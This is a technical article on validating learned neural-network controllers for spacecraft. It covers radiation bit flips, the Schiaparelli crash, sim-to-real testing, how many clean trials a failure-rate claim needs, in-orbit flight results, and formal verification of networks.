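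A low average can also hide rare, large errors. Church and Nikolian's best system still failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often by mistaking the nearly symmetrical satellite for its mirror image. At one image per second, evenly spaced failures would occur about every 12 minutes. The failures were often on images that were almost black or flooded with glare. Checking the estimated distance caught few of them, because that distance is usually plausible even when the satellite's orientation is mirrored. The network's own confidence was more useful. For a single 840-million-weight network, discarding the 2% of images with the lowest confidence removed every error above 30 degrees, although the researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

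Their test was also easier than a real approach. It involved a single satellite of known shape, and the network received images already cropped using the true pose. The dataset also excludes the worst glare, because Park and colleagues removed sunlamp photographs in which glare kept a person from estimating the pose even roughly. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) lists this as a limitation and notes that an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, can still make out a spacecraft in such glare. The 1.56-degree figure therefore does not cover the most extreme glare, which a spacecraft may well meet in orbit.

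The effect of an image error depends on the rest of the loop. In *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025), a pose network fed a navigation filter, which combines successive measurements into one estimate. The network did worse on laboratory photographs than on rendered images of the same approach, but the filter calculated almost the same uncertainty for both during most of the approach. A filter can average out scattered errors, but if its calculated uncertainty stays the same while the measurements get worse, that uncertainty may also be too low.

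### Radiation and stored weights

Radiation can change the network itself. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, explain that a high-energy particle leaves a trail of charge in a chip, and that enough charge turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If that bit belongs to a weight, the network computes a slightly different function until the computer reloads a clean copy. The altered network is not the one engineers tested, and a proof of local robustness does not cover it, because the proof compares the outputs of one unchanged f.

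Many small computers store each neural network weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127, along with a scale factor. If the stored value is 20 and the scale is 0.01, the network multiplies an input by 0.20. Flipping the lowest bit changes 20 to 21 and the multiplier to 0.21, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit changes 20 to −108 and the multiplier to −1.08, so an input of 3 adds −3.24 to the next unit's sum instead of 0.60. The error can be far larger with 32-bit floating-point weights, where one flip can turn 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷.

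Later layers may amplify or hide such an error. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites work in which single flips in the highest bits of weights made a network's output nearly random. Ma and Bloom cite another study in which, for many pairs of bits, the higher bit was not the more harmful. Engineers therefore cannot rank the dangerous bits by position alone and have to flip them and observe the effect, which is called fault injection.

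*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested robustness to radiation by aiming a neutron beam at a chip running a small neural network that communicates in pulses. The beam flipped 492 bits in the weight memory, about one every 46 seconds. The network used only 3.9% of that memory, so a flip that could affect it came about once every 20 minutes. Flips in orbit are much rarer, since such beams pack a long exposure into a few hours.

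A beam test shows that an output went wrong but reveals little about how the error spread, so *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) injected faults into a detailed simulation of a chip, where the researchers could follow each one. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) notes that earlier studies estimated the chance of a wrong output after a fault but did not consider how the result changes with the number of faults in a single run.

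Each of the usual protections has a cost or a gap:

- Running three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote needs more than three times the chip area and power.
- Error-correcting memory takes extra storage, and the common type corrects one flipped bit per word but only detects two.
- Clipping, which cuts off abnormally large values inside the network, suits networks that sort inputs into classes. It suits control less well, because the size of a torque matters as well as its direction.
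- Storing weights as 8-bit numbers rules out the enormous values but loses some accuracy.
- Fault-aware training damages the network on purpose during training, so that it learns not to depend on any single weight.

Ma and Bloom add a repair step to fault-aware training. They train the network so that its weights follow a smooth pattern. In operation, the software looks for weights that break the pattern and recalculates them from the undamaged ones. In simulations of six prediction tasks, the repaired networks could run about twice as long between reloads before their error rose by 5%, compared with 1.6 times as long for error-correcting memory. For a 50% rise, the figures were 1.96 for the repaired networks and 1.07 for error-correcting memory. Error-correcting memory probably did badly because a third of the simulated strikes flipped several neighbouring bits at once. The simulation assumed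 that radiation spared the scale factors and the working copy of the weights. It also measured only prediction error, which does not show how a satellite would move with a damaged network steering it.

### The loss of Schiaparelli

On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars after a sensor briefly reached the limit of its range. The software was conventional, but the failure shows how a disturbance outside the expected set W can pass through a system in which no part has broken. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the inquiry board's report, gives the sequence in Universal Time:

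1. At 14:45:23 the lander released its parachute at about twice the speed of sound. As the parachute filled, the lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second, faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to say that it had reached its limit.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. In fact it was swinging to and fro. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.
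3. The swinging died away, and the lander descended normally. At 14:46:19 its radar came on and correctly measured the distance to the ground.
4. To get the altitude, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.
5. A check found that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible. It kept the wrong orientation.
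6. With the altitude apparently below zero, the software released the parachute at 14:46:49, fired the thrusters two seconds later and shut them off after three more.
7. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 14:47:28, at roughly 150 metres per second.

According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, and the lander also switched on the systems meant for use on the ground.

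The inquiry found no sign of a faulty sensor, and the software worked as specified. The engineers had planned for too small a set of disturbances. They had tested the landing with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied conditions. Their parachute model left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed, and the board concluded that this pulsing alone could explain the violent swinging. When NASA ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. One of the original runs had shown a rotation rate above 150 degrees per second, but nobody had examined the worst combinations of conditions around it.

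The other main error concerned how long the flag stayed set, which the engineers believed was 15 milliseconds but nobody had measured when the sensor was delivered. At 150 degrees per second, a wrong assumption adds about 2 degrees of error over 15 milliseconds but can add 150 over a full second. Tolker-Nielsen writes that with a 15-millisecond flag the landing would probably have succeeded, and the other weaknesses might never have been discovered. A single successful flight would have been poor evidence of robustness.

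The board recommended simple plausibility checks. An altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down.

### Training on varied conditions

A learned controller trained in Schiaparelli's simulator would have had no practice with such swinging either. Developers try to avoid this problem by programming the simulator to change quantities such as the craft's mass, the strength of its thrusters and the noise in its sensors before each training run. A network that works for only one mass then scores badly on most runs, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range. For images, developers vary colours, textures and lighting.

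In Park and colleagues' test, the benefit of randomising textures varied between sets of images. KRN's orientation error fell from 44.5 to 36.1 degrees on lightbox photographs and from 81.0 to 62.9 degrees on sunlamp photographs, but both were still far too large for docking. On the 25 photographs from orbit, the orientation error fell from 86.0 to 20.6 degrees, while the position error grew from 2.6 to 4.1 metres.

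The benefit of varied training sometimes extends beyond the training conditions. Lu and colleagues cite a learned attitude controller that adapted to disturbance torques it had not encountered in training, and a few controllers trained on varied conditions have since turned real satellites. Ma and Bloom trained their networks on a different kind of damage from the bit flips used in the test, and found that this changed the result by only about 3%. But handling one unfamiliar disturbance does not show that a controller will handle another, because training adjusts the weights using only the training runs and does not limit what the network does under other conditions. ECSS cautions that new inputs still have to come from the same distribution as the training data.

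Training does not guarantee robustness inside the range either, because it usually maximises an average score. Suppose a cautious controller scores 100 on every run, while a bolder one scores 101 but crashes once in 1,000 runs. The bolder one has the higher average unless a crash scores below −899. Random sampling can also miss the worst cases. If ten conditions vary independently, the chance that all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in 10 billion, so a million runs will almost certainly miss that combination.

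A controller can be trained for the worst case in a stated set of conditions instead of the average case. Lu and colleagues list this only as a potential use for spacecraft, suited to bounded uncertainty in quantities such as inertia or gravity. They say developers would have to justify the set and report both worst-case and normal performance, and that randomised tests are not a substitute for worst-case training.

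## What tests on Earth can and cannot show

Engineers usually train a learned controller in a simulator, but a real spacecraft never behaves in quite the same way. The resulting difference in the controller's behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers try to find and narrow this gap before launch by testing under increasingly realistic conditions. They cannot close it completely, because no laboratory fully reproduces space and realistic tests are expensive, so few are run.

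### Conditions that no laboratory combines

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues write in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) that space conditions such as radiation, gravity and dust cannot be completely replicated on Earth. Engineers can imitate most conditions one at a time, but each imitation is incomplete.

| Condition in space | Usual substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|
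| Long weightlessness | Drop towers, aircraft flying parabolas | Anything that takes longer than about 9 seconds in a tower or 20 in an aircraft |
| Motion without friction | A vehicle floating on air over a granite table | Up-and-down motion and two of the three kinds of rotation |
| Vacuum, heat and cold | A thermal vacuum chamber | Free motion |
| Radiation | A particle beam aimed at a chip | The mix of particles in orbit, and years of slow exposure |
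| Sunlight | A lamp in a dark room | Often the Sun's full brightness, and the Earth moving past behind the target |
| Contact between floating craft | Robot arms, or mock-ups in a water tank | Free recoil in the case of arms; motion without drag in the case of water |

Small imperfections in a ground substitute for space conditions can have a larger effect than the one being tested. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite described in *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), has reaction wheels that each supply at most 2 millinewton-metres of torque. Engineers could balance such a satellite on a ball-shaped air bearing, which lets it turn about all three axes. But if its centre of mass were a tenth of a millimetre to one side of the pivot, gravity would exert a torque of about 4 millinewton-metres (4.2 × 9.8 × 0.0001 newton-metres), about twice what one wheel can supply.

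A test chamber can also add disturbances. When the InnoCube team measured sensor noise in a vacuum chamber, the cooling units vibrated and produced magnetic interference. The team therefore cooled a ground copy of the satellite, switched off the pumps and the cooling, and recorded data while the copy slowly warmed up.

Conditions in orbit act together, which makes them harder to reproduce on Earth than any one condition alone. When a satellite comes out of the Earth's shadow, it warms up on one side, its gyroscopes drift with the temperature, and glare reaches its cameras. As the controller responds, the satellite turns freely. A chamber can reproduce the warming, a lamp can reproduce the glare, and an air bearing can allow free turning, but hardly any laboratory can do all of this for a whole spacecraft at once. Long exposure to orbital conditions is even harder to reproduce. For example,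 equipment for recycling water has worked on Earth and then failed in orbit.

### The ladder of tests

Engineers normally start with cheap tests that are not very realistic and move on to more expensive, more realistic ones. A 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes a CubeSat project that followed most of this sequence. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, and its partners trained a neural network to point a sensor on a shoebox-sized satellite in a requested direction while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

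Testing starts with simulation. The team trained the network on textbook equations of motion and ran thousands of tests with the same equations. Some of these were adaptive stress tests, in which a program searches for conditions that make the controller fail. The team then switched to a more detailed model of the actual satellite. Simulation is fast and harmless and exposes bad designs early, but it includes only the physics that someone has programmed into it.

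In a processor-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on the type of processor that will fly, while a second computer simulates the satellite and updates the sensor readings in response to the controller's commands. Recorded sensor readings could be used to check that the processor gives answers on time, but not whether the controller's actions work, because the recordings do not change when it acts. If the controller turned the sensor away from the Sun, the recording would still show the Sun getting closer.

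Ten processor tests revealed two problems: the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software calculated the pointing directions incorrectly. The team had not fixed either problem after thousands of earlier simulations. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, an account of research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that the main limitation of such tests is the lack of real physics and realistic sensor data.

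A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real equipment to a simulation. In the CubeSat's eight tests, the commands went through a twin of the board that controls the satellite's orientation, and a simulator calculated how the satellite would move. Such tests can reveal faulty connections, delays and noise. The team did not measure the force the wheels produced or deliberately break a sensor or wheel to see how the network would react.

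The next stage of testing uses robot arms or drones, which can carry real cameras along the path of a simulated spacecraft. Laboratories usually scale down the distances, so 1,000 metres in space might become 1 metre in the room. An arm that is off by 1 centimetre then represents a spacecraft that is off by 10 metres, which severely tests how the controller copes with noise. The Air Force laboratory flies drones and uses software to make them follow orbital equations. These drones are useful for testing how several craft work together, but they hold themselves up with rotors, so they reveal little about how a thruster pushes a floating body. The CubeSat team skipped this stage because its network did not use a camera.

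Most research on learned controllers tests them only in simulation. Lu and colleagues sorted 203 papers by the most realistic test each reported. Three papers, covering two flights, reported tests in orbit. Another four used a physical testbed, five had hardware in the loop, and two tested the processor or flight software. The other 189, or 93% of the total, relied on simulation, except for a few that fitted no category.

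Even a test with real hardware may not test the learned software. In one study that Lu and colleagues cite, eight vehicles floating on air followed paths computed beforehand, so the learned software never controlled them live. On OPS-SAT, a European test satellite, experimenters tested software, timing and wheel commands for a learned controller, but that controller never steered the satellite.

### How many clean trials it takes

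Because the most realistic tests are expensive, engineers often have to judge a controller from a few trials. Suppose it fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

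For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights, close to the exact figure of 2,995.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

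The table uses the exact formula because the approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is small (for n = 7, it gives 43%). An upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. Seven trials without a failure are too few to distinguish a controller that never fails from one that fails on a third of its attempts.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. InnoCube could fit seven turns into a 15-minute session, so at one session a day, 30,000 turns would take almost 12 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

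The rule also overstates how much real trials show, because they seldom meet its assumptions. Seven turns within a quarter of an hour share the same temperature, wheels and software settings, so they are less informative than seven turns in different months. The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software, as the CubeSat team did after its processor tests. Adaptive stress tests do not count, because the program picks difficult conditions instead of random ones. They are good at finding faults but do not measure how often faults will occur.

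### What happened in three flights

Astrobee, the robot in Stanford's experiment on the International Space Station, is a 30-centimetre cube propelled by fans. In a separate project, the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced Astrobee's standard motion controller with a small neural network. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The network receives the robot's speed, its rate of turn, and its distance from the target position and orientation, and outputs three forces and three torques. It was trained on 10,000 simulated Astrobees at once.

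The training had 22 stages. In the first, every simulated robot had to move to the same nearby spot without turning. Later stages varied the target position, the target orientation and the robot's mass, because the real robot might be carrying extra equipment. A simulated robot moved up a stage only after it had kept its reward above a threshold for long enough. In the final simulated test, the network trained in stages ended up within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the target in about 92% of cases, compared with about 10% for a network trained without stages. The second network was also trained on a different range of targets and always with the same mass, so the staging may not explain the whole difference.

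The team then tried the staged network on a ground copy of the robot floating over a granite table. The network completed its moves with and without a robotic arm attached, which tested a real change in mass, though only in a flat plane. On 27 May 2025 the network flew in orbit. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, report that the test consisted of eight manoeuvres over about seven minutes.

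In the first manoeuvre, the robot left its dock to move half a metre and stopped short, but within the tolerance. Its first attempt to dock again failed. The software detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded while the radio link was down. The team suspects that the robot's position estimate was wrong but could not establish the cause from the data.

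If the eight manoeuvres were alike, one failure among them would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 47%. The network also performed worse than the standard controller in simulation and on the granite table. Chapin and colleagues compared the network's flight with a simulation of the standard controller, so they did not compare the two under the same real conditions in orbit. The team trained three networks and flew one. Stewart and colleagues believe that their other simulated results would also have held up in orbit if there had been time to test them. They may be right, but the flight is not evidence for this.

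The InnoCube experiment, called LeLaR after the German for "learning attitude control", produced more data. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units and sets the torque of three reaction wheels once a second. In training, the team varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis and added 20% to the sensor noise measured in the vacuum chamber. On 30 October 2025, a first version rotated the real satellite and took 114 seconds to settle within 1 degree of its target. The team then trained it further for a billion simulated steps, mainly to keep the satellite within a new limit on its turning speed.

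On 17 December the improved network made seven turns, six of them the same 120-degree turn, and settled within 1 degree on every axis each time. InnoCube's conventional controller had attempted the same series two days earlier and succeeded in three of the seven turns. In a second series with more varied turns, the network succeeded six times out of six and the conventional controller twice. If the two were equally good, the chance that all eight failures would be the conventional controller's is less than one in 1,000.

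But the comparison does not show that learned control is better in general. Djebko and colleagues say that nobody had tuned the conventional controller for high performance, because the satellite's own mission never needed pointing better than about 17 degrees. The network had received a bonus in training for getting within 1 degree. When the team loosened the target to 1.8 degrees, the conventional controller passed all seven turns in the first series, and at 2 degrees it passed all six in the second. The conventional controller also moved the wheels more smoothly. A fair comparison would use a conventional controller tuned for the same target as the network.

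The figure of 1 degree also comes from the satellite's own gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the software set an assumed starting orientation and then added up the measured turning rates. A leftover gyroscope error of 0.02 degrees per second, about what the chamber tests suggested for one axis, would build up to 2.4 degrees in two minutes without appearing in the results. This is acceptable for testing whether the network could drive the measured error to zero, which was the team's purpose, but it does not establish where the satellite was really pointing.

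The most encouraging result is that the network reached its target despite faults that its simulator did not contain. After being switched on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the three did not start together. At low speeds the wheels sometimes stopped responding, and the speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The network kept making corrections, and the safety cage never had to shut it off.

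The CubeSat network chose pointing directions, and conventional software turned the satellite towards them. In orbit, the network kept to the requested direction while the Sun was far from it and chose directions further away as the Sun came closer. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor drifted more than 30 degrees from the requested direction. This broke the pointing requirement but kept the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, which was the right priority because the Sun could have damaged it.

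Hobbs and colleagues report that the simulation, the processor tests and the hardware tests matched the flight closely. The satellite's orientation in the tests usually differed from its orientation in flight by less than 5 degrees, but the difference was larger while the satellite was settling after big turns. They conclude that tests on the ground can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they made the comparison after the flight, starting each ground test from the satellite's actual initial state.

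The team had a good reason for this, because nobody can know that state precisely days in advance. The comparison shows that the models contained the right physics for this manoeuvre. A prediction made before the flight would be stronger evidence. The team could have published a range of expected errors, based on many possible starting states, and then checked whether the flight's errors fell inside it. Without that range, a reader cannot tell how much a different result would have surprised the team.

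### Why more simulated runs do not remove the simulator's errors

Simulations can provide many more test runs than the few available flights, but they vary only the conditions that engineers choose to vary. Chapin and colleagues see the benefit of reinforcement learning in training on hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations to "fully cover the space of possible scenarios". However, a hundred thousand runs with different masses will not include a wheel that does not respond to commands for 20 seconds unless someone thought to simulate that fault.

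In simulation, InnoCube's six identical turns each took 36 or 38 seconds to settle, with an average of 37. In orbit they took between 44 and 96 seconds, with an average of 69. A million more simulated turns would determine the simulated average to within a tiny fraction of a second, but it would still be about 32 seconds too short, because repetition reduces random error but not the simulator's error. For the same reason, more simulation runs would not have saved Schiaparelli, whose parachute model was incomplete.

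*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks whether a few real trials and a large number of simulated ones can together support valid conclusions about real performance. One standard method is to repeat each real trial in the simulator and use the average difference as a correction:

estimate = average of N simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over n paired trials

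The squared uncertainty of the estimate is roughly a²/N + b²/n, where N is the number of simulated turns, n is the number of real turns, a is the spread of the simulated results and b is the spread of the differences between simulated and real results. Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. For the InnoCube turns, b is about 22 seconds and n is 6, so the uncertainty cannot fall below 22/√6, or about 9 seconds. The six real turns alone give almost the same uncertainty. The simulator adds little because it did not predict which turns would be slow. A simulator that did would make b small, and a few flights would then give a much more precise estimate.

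The method helps even less with rare failures. If nothing goes wrong in seven real trials or in the matching simulations, the correction is zero, and a fault that the simulator doesn't model could still occur in up to about a third of real trials. A failure in simulation therefore usually deserves more attention than a success, because it shows that either the controller is weak or the model is wrong, and engineers can investigate both possibilities.

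Engineers can also use real trials to improve the simulator. After a failed transfer, they can add the missing effect, retrain and test again, which may take an afternoon on the ground. The InnoCube team could have used its flight data to improve its model of the wheels, but chose not to because it wanted to see how the network performed without this correction. The team argues that such tuning after launch is often infeasible for a deep-space probe.

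### Crewed and irreversible operations

The three flights show that networks trained in simulation can control real hardware in orbit and tolerate at least some faults that nobody modelled. A few years ago there was no such evidence. The teams sensibly chose flights in which a failure would do little harm. InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and gains power even while tumbling, so the team could switch everything off if a turn went wrong. Astrobee flew slowly inside a cabin, with its standard controller ready to take over. The CubeSat's network could point the satellite badly but could not change its orbit.

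The controllers also had time to recover. A wheel that starts 20 seconds late delays a picture, but Schiaparelli's thrusters were supposed to fire for only 30 seconds before landing, so a 20-second delay would have been fatal. The InnoCube result is good evidence that a network can recover from a late start when it has minutes to do so. It provides little evidence of how a controller would perform with no time to recover, even one with the same design and training.

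NASA required the companies that built its commercial crew capsules to show that the estimated chance of losing the crew was no more than one in 270 per mission. If the steering software were allowed a tenth of that risk, it could fail fatally on no more than one mission in 2,700. Demonstrating this through flights alone would take about 8,100 missions without a failure. The 13 successful turns in InnoCube's two series put an upper bound of 21% on the chance of failure per turn.

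That comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody certifies conventional spacecraft by counting flights either. Engineers combine tests with analysis of the design, and for a conventional controller the analysis provides much of the evidence. Chapin and colleagues note that engineers can mathematically analyse classical control software for correctness, and that reinforcement learning does not yet offer the same level of formal verification. The shortage of flights is therefore a bigger problem for learned controllers. For crewed or irreversible operations, the present flight record justifies further trials with a reliable backup, but not giving a learned controller sole control.

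### The trust gap

More flights would help, but operators are reluctant to provide them. Hobbs and colleagues call this a "trust gap". Operators do not trust learned controllers that have had too little testing, so they do not allow much more of it. The 2025 paper by Hobbs and colleagues says that high launch costs also make many organisations unwilling to launch experimental control software. The 2022 paper by Hobbs and colleagues adds that a mistake during a test could cause a collision, whose debris might then cause others.

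The 2022 paper describes several ways to limit the consequences of a failed test. The simplest is to let the software decide what it would do without letting it act, while people compare its choices with their own. NASA introduced AEGIS, the program that picks rocks for a rover's laser, this way, letting it carry out more and more of the steps before it took a measurement by itself.

While the software only monitors the system, another controller operates it, so this method cannot show how the software would handle the results of its own decisions. Suppose a learned controller for cabin air would always open a valve slightly too far. In any single minute, its choice would look almost the same as the conventional controller's, but if it were in charge, the small errors would add up and the pressure would drift. Monitoring can reveal bad choices, but the software still needs to be tested in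 the control loop.

Engineers can test a docking controller in orbit before bringing two spacecraft close together. First, a real satellite practises with a partner simulated by a computer on the ground, so the two cannot collide. Two real satellites can then fly 50 kilometres apart while their software treats the distance as 1 kilometre. They approach each other only after that. Every stage tests the controller with real thrusters and sensors, but the cameras see no real target until the last one.

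People can also trust a system more than the evidence justifies. The 2022 paper separates trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, how competent the system is for the authority it has. It proposes two nine-level scales, one for the readiness of the technology and one for the trust of the people involved. High trust with low readiness is overconfidence. The three flights would probably count as about level 7 for readiness, which is a demonstration of a prototype in the environment where it will be used. Level 9 requires successful missions in several programmes. The top level of the trust scale requires operators in general to accept and understand the system, including under conditions known to cause errors.

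A controller's good record at low stakes does not guarantee that it will perform well at high ones, so earlier evidence falls short each time the controller receives more authority. Better evidence is hardest to get for operations that cannot be tried first at low stakes. NASA tested the parts of the Curiosity rover's landing system separately on Earth, but the whole sequence, in which a hovering platform lowered the rover on cables, ran for the first time on Mars in August 2012.

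## Proving what a controller will do

A test shows what a controller does in one case, while a formal proof covers every case inside a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, including cases nobody thought to try. The proof gives no evidence about anything the model leaves out. NASA learned both the strength and the limit of proof from Remote Agent, an AI program that ran the Deep Space 1 probe for 35 hours in May 1999.

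### Remote Agent

Remote Agent had a planner that turned goals into tasks, an executive that carried them out, and a diagnosis program that detected failures and suggested repairs. The executive ran many tasks at once. Such software is hard to test because its behaviour can depend on how the computer interleaves the tasks' steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and testers do not control which of these occurs.

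In model checking, a computer explores every state that a simplified version of the software can reach. If a state breaks a specified property, the computer prints the steps that led there. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to the core of the executive in 1997. Condensing about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model took them 12 person-weeks. Each search then took at most 20 seconds and typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states. They found five errors. Four came from steps running in an unexpected order, and the fifth only wasted time. The developers said they probably would not have found the errors otherwise.

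One of the errors was in a task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft:

1. The task checks a counter, sees that no new event has arrived, and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, an event arrives. The wake-up signal goes out, but no task is asleep to receive it.
3. The task falls asleep and misses the event.

Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

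Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By the next morning its executive had stopped, because another part of the code contained the same error. Two tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of system tests had not revealed the bug, and McHale quotes Muscettola, of the Remote Agent team, as saying that it had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. The team found the cause that afternoon and completed the experiment that Friday. It also wrote a patch, but the mission decided not to send it, because it had had little testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

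Havelund's group then spent a weekend testing whether model checking could have caught the deadlock, without being told where it was. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another modelled those lines and ran the checker, which found the deadlock. The experiment was not quite blind, since members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, but it is still good evidence that model checking finds errors that thousands of ordinary runs miss.

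The 1997 analysis could not have caught the error that occurred in flight, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. The analysis could also have missed errors in the code it did cover, because the model checker exhaustively searched only the 500-line model, and nobody had proved that this model kept every error in the original code.

SPIN can visit every state because the model has a finite number of them. A learned controller takes inputs such as distance and speed, which vary continuously, so a proof about it must cover whole ranges of values at once.

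### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the speed at which a spacecraft approaches a docking port. Its input is the distance x in metres, its output is a speed in metres per minute, and it has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

speed = a − b

Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 at distances from 0 to 2 metres. Testing individual distances cannot prove this because there are infinitely many. Interval arithmetic passes the whole range through the network in one calculation. If x is between 0 and 2, then a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

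These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. The true range is 0 to 1, but the calculation allowed for a = 2 together with b = 0, which no single distance produces.

Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. For distances from 1 to 1.5 metres, a is between 1 and 1.5 and b is between 0 and 0.5, so the speed is between 0.5 and 1.5. The speed also stays at or below 1.5 in the other three half-metre pieces, which completes the proof.

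A better method keeps track of formulas as well as numbers. Above 1 metre, both neurons are active and the speed is x − (x − 1), which is 1. Below 1 metre, b is 0 and the speed is x. Together, these two formulas give the exact range of speeds. When a neuron might be either active or inactive, many verification programs enclose its output between two straight lines, which is quick but loses some accuracy.

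Checking each possibility separately would give an exact result, but every undecided neuron can double the number of combinations. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Verification programs can rule out most of them early, but not always. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

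### Following the whole loop

Engineers can compute every state the closed loop can reach, because a bound on one command does not show where the spacecraft will go. They start with a set of possible states, bound the commands the network could give, and use the equations of motion to enclose all the states that could follow. They repeat this for every step up to a chosen time. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no path from the starting set is unsafe during that time.

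The enclosing sets can grow even when the real ones shrink. Suppose the tiny network gives a new command every half minute, so the next distance is x − 0.5 × speed. The distance starts between 0 and 2 metres, and the speed is between 0 and 1. A crude calculation puts the next distance between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 = 2, where a negative distance means the craft has hit the port. A craft at 0 metres actually stays there, and one at 2 metres moves to 1.5. The calculation combined the shortest distance with the highest speed, which never occur together. After 40 steps the calculated range is −20 to 2 metres, although by then every real craft would be almost exactly at the port.

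Practical programs limit this growth by carrying formulas that link each command to the state that produced it, and by splitting the starting set. Sasaki and colleagues report on an annual comparison of such programs. Four took part in 2026, with these results on three of the 12 tasks:

| Task | Hidden layers of the network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a rigid body | 3 × 64 neurons | 3 seconds | Proved in 3 to 7 seconds with each of three programs |
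| Holding a drone's altitude | 3 × 64 | 5 seconds | Proved in 33 seconds with CORA and 58 minutes with CROWN-Reach; with JuliaReach, only for a starting set a hundredth as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 seconds | Not proved |
| Docking with starting speeds halved | 2 × 256 | 40 seconds | Proved in 7 seconds with JuliaReach |

The turning task is the closest to something that has flown, since its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the one that turned the InnoCube satellite in 2025. But the proof shows only that the body avoids one unsafe region for 30 control steps, or 3 seconds, from a starting set 0.01 units wide in each of six variables. InnoCube's turns in orbit took far longer.

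In the docking task, a 12-kilogram craft starts 70 to 106 metres from its target along each of two axes, moving at up to 0.28 metres per second along each. For 40 seconds its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Simulations suggest that the network obeys this limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to the limit being nonlinear, a feature none of the other 11 tasks has. A narrow margin probably contributes. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the craft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so the proof fails if the calculated speeds there are more than 7 millimetres per second too high. Halving the starting speeds widens the margin to about 20 centimetres per second, and JuliaReach then completes the proof in seconds.

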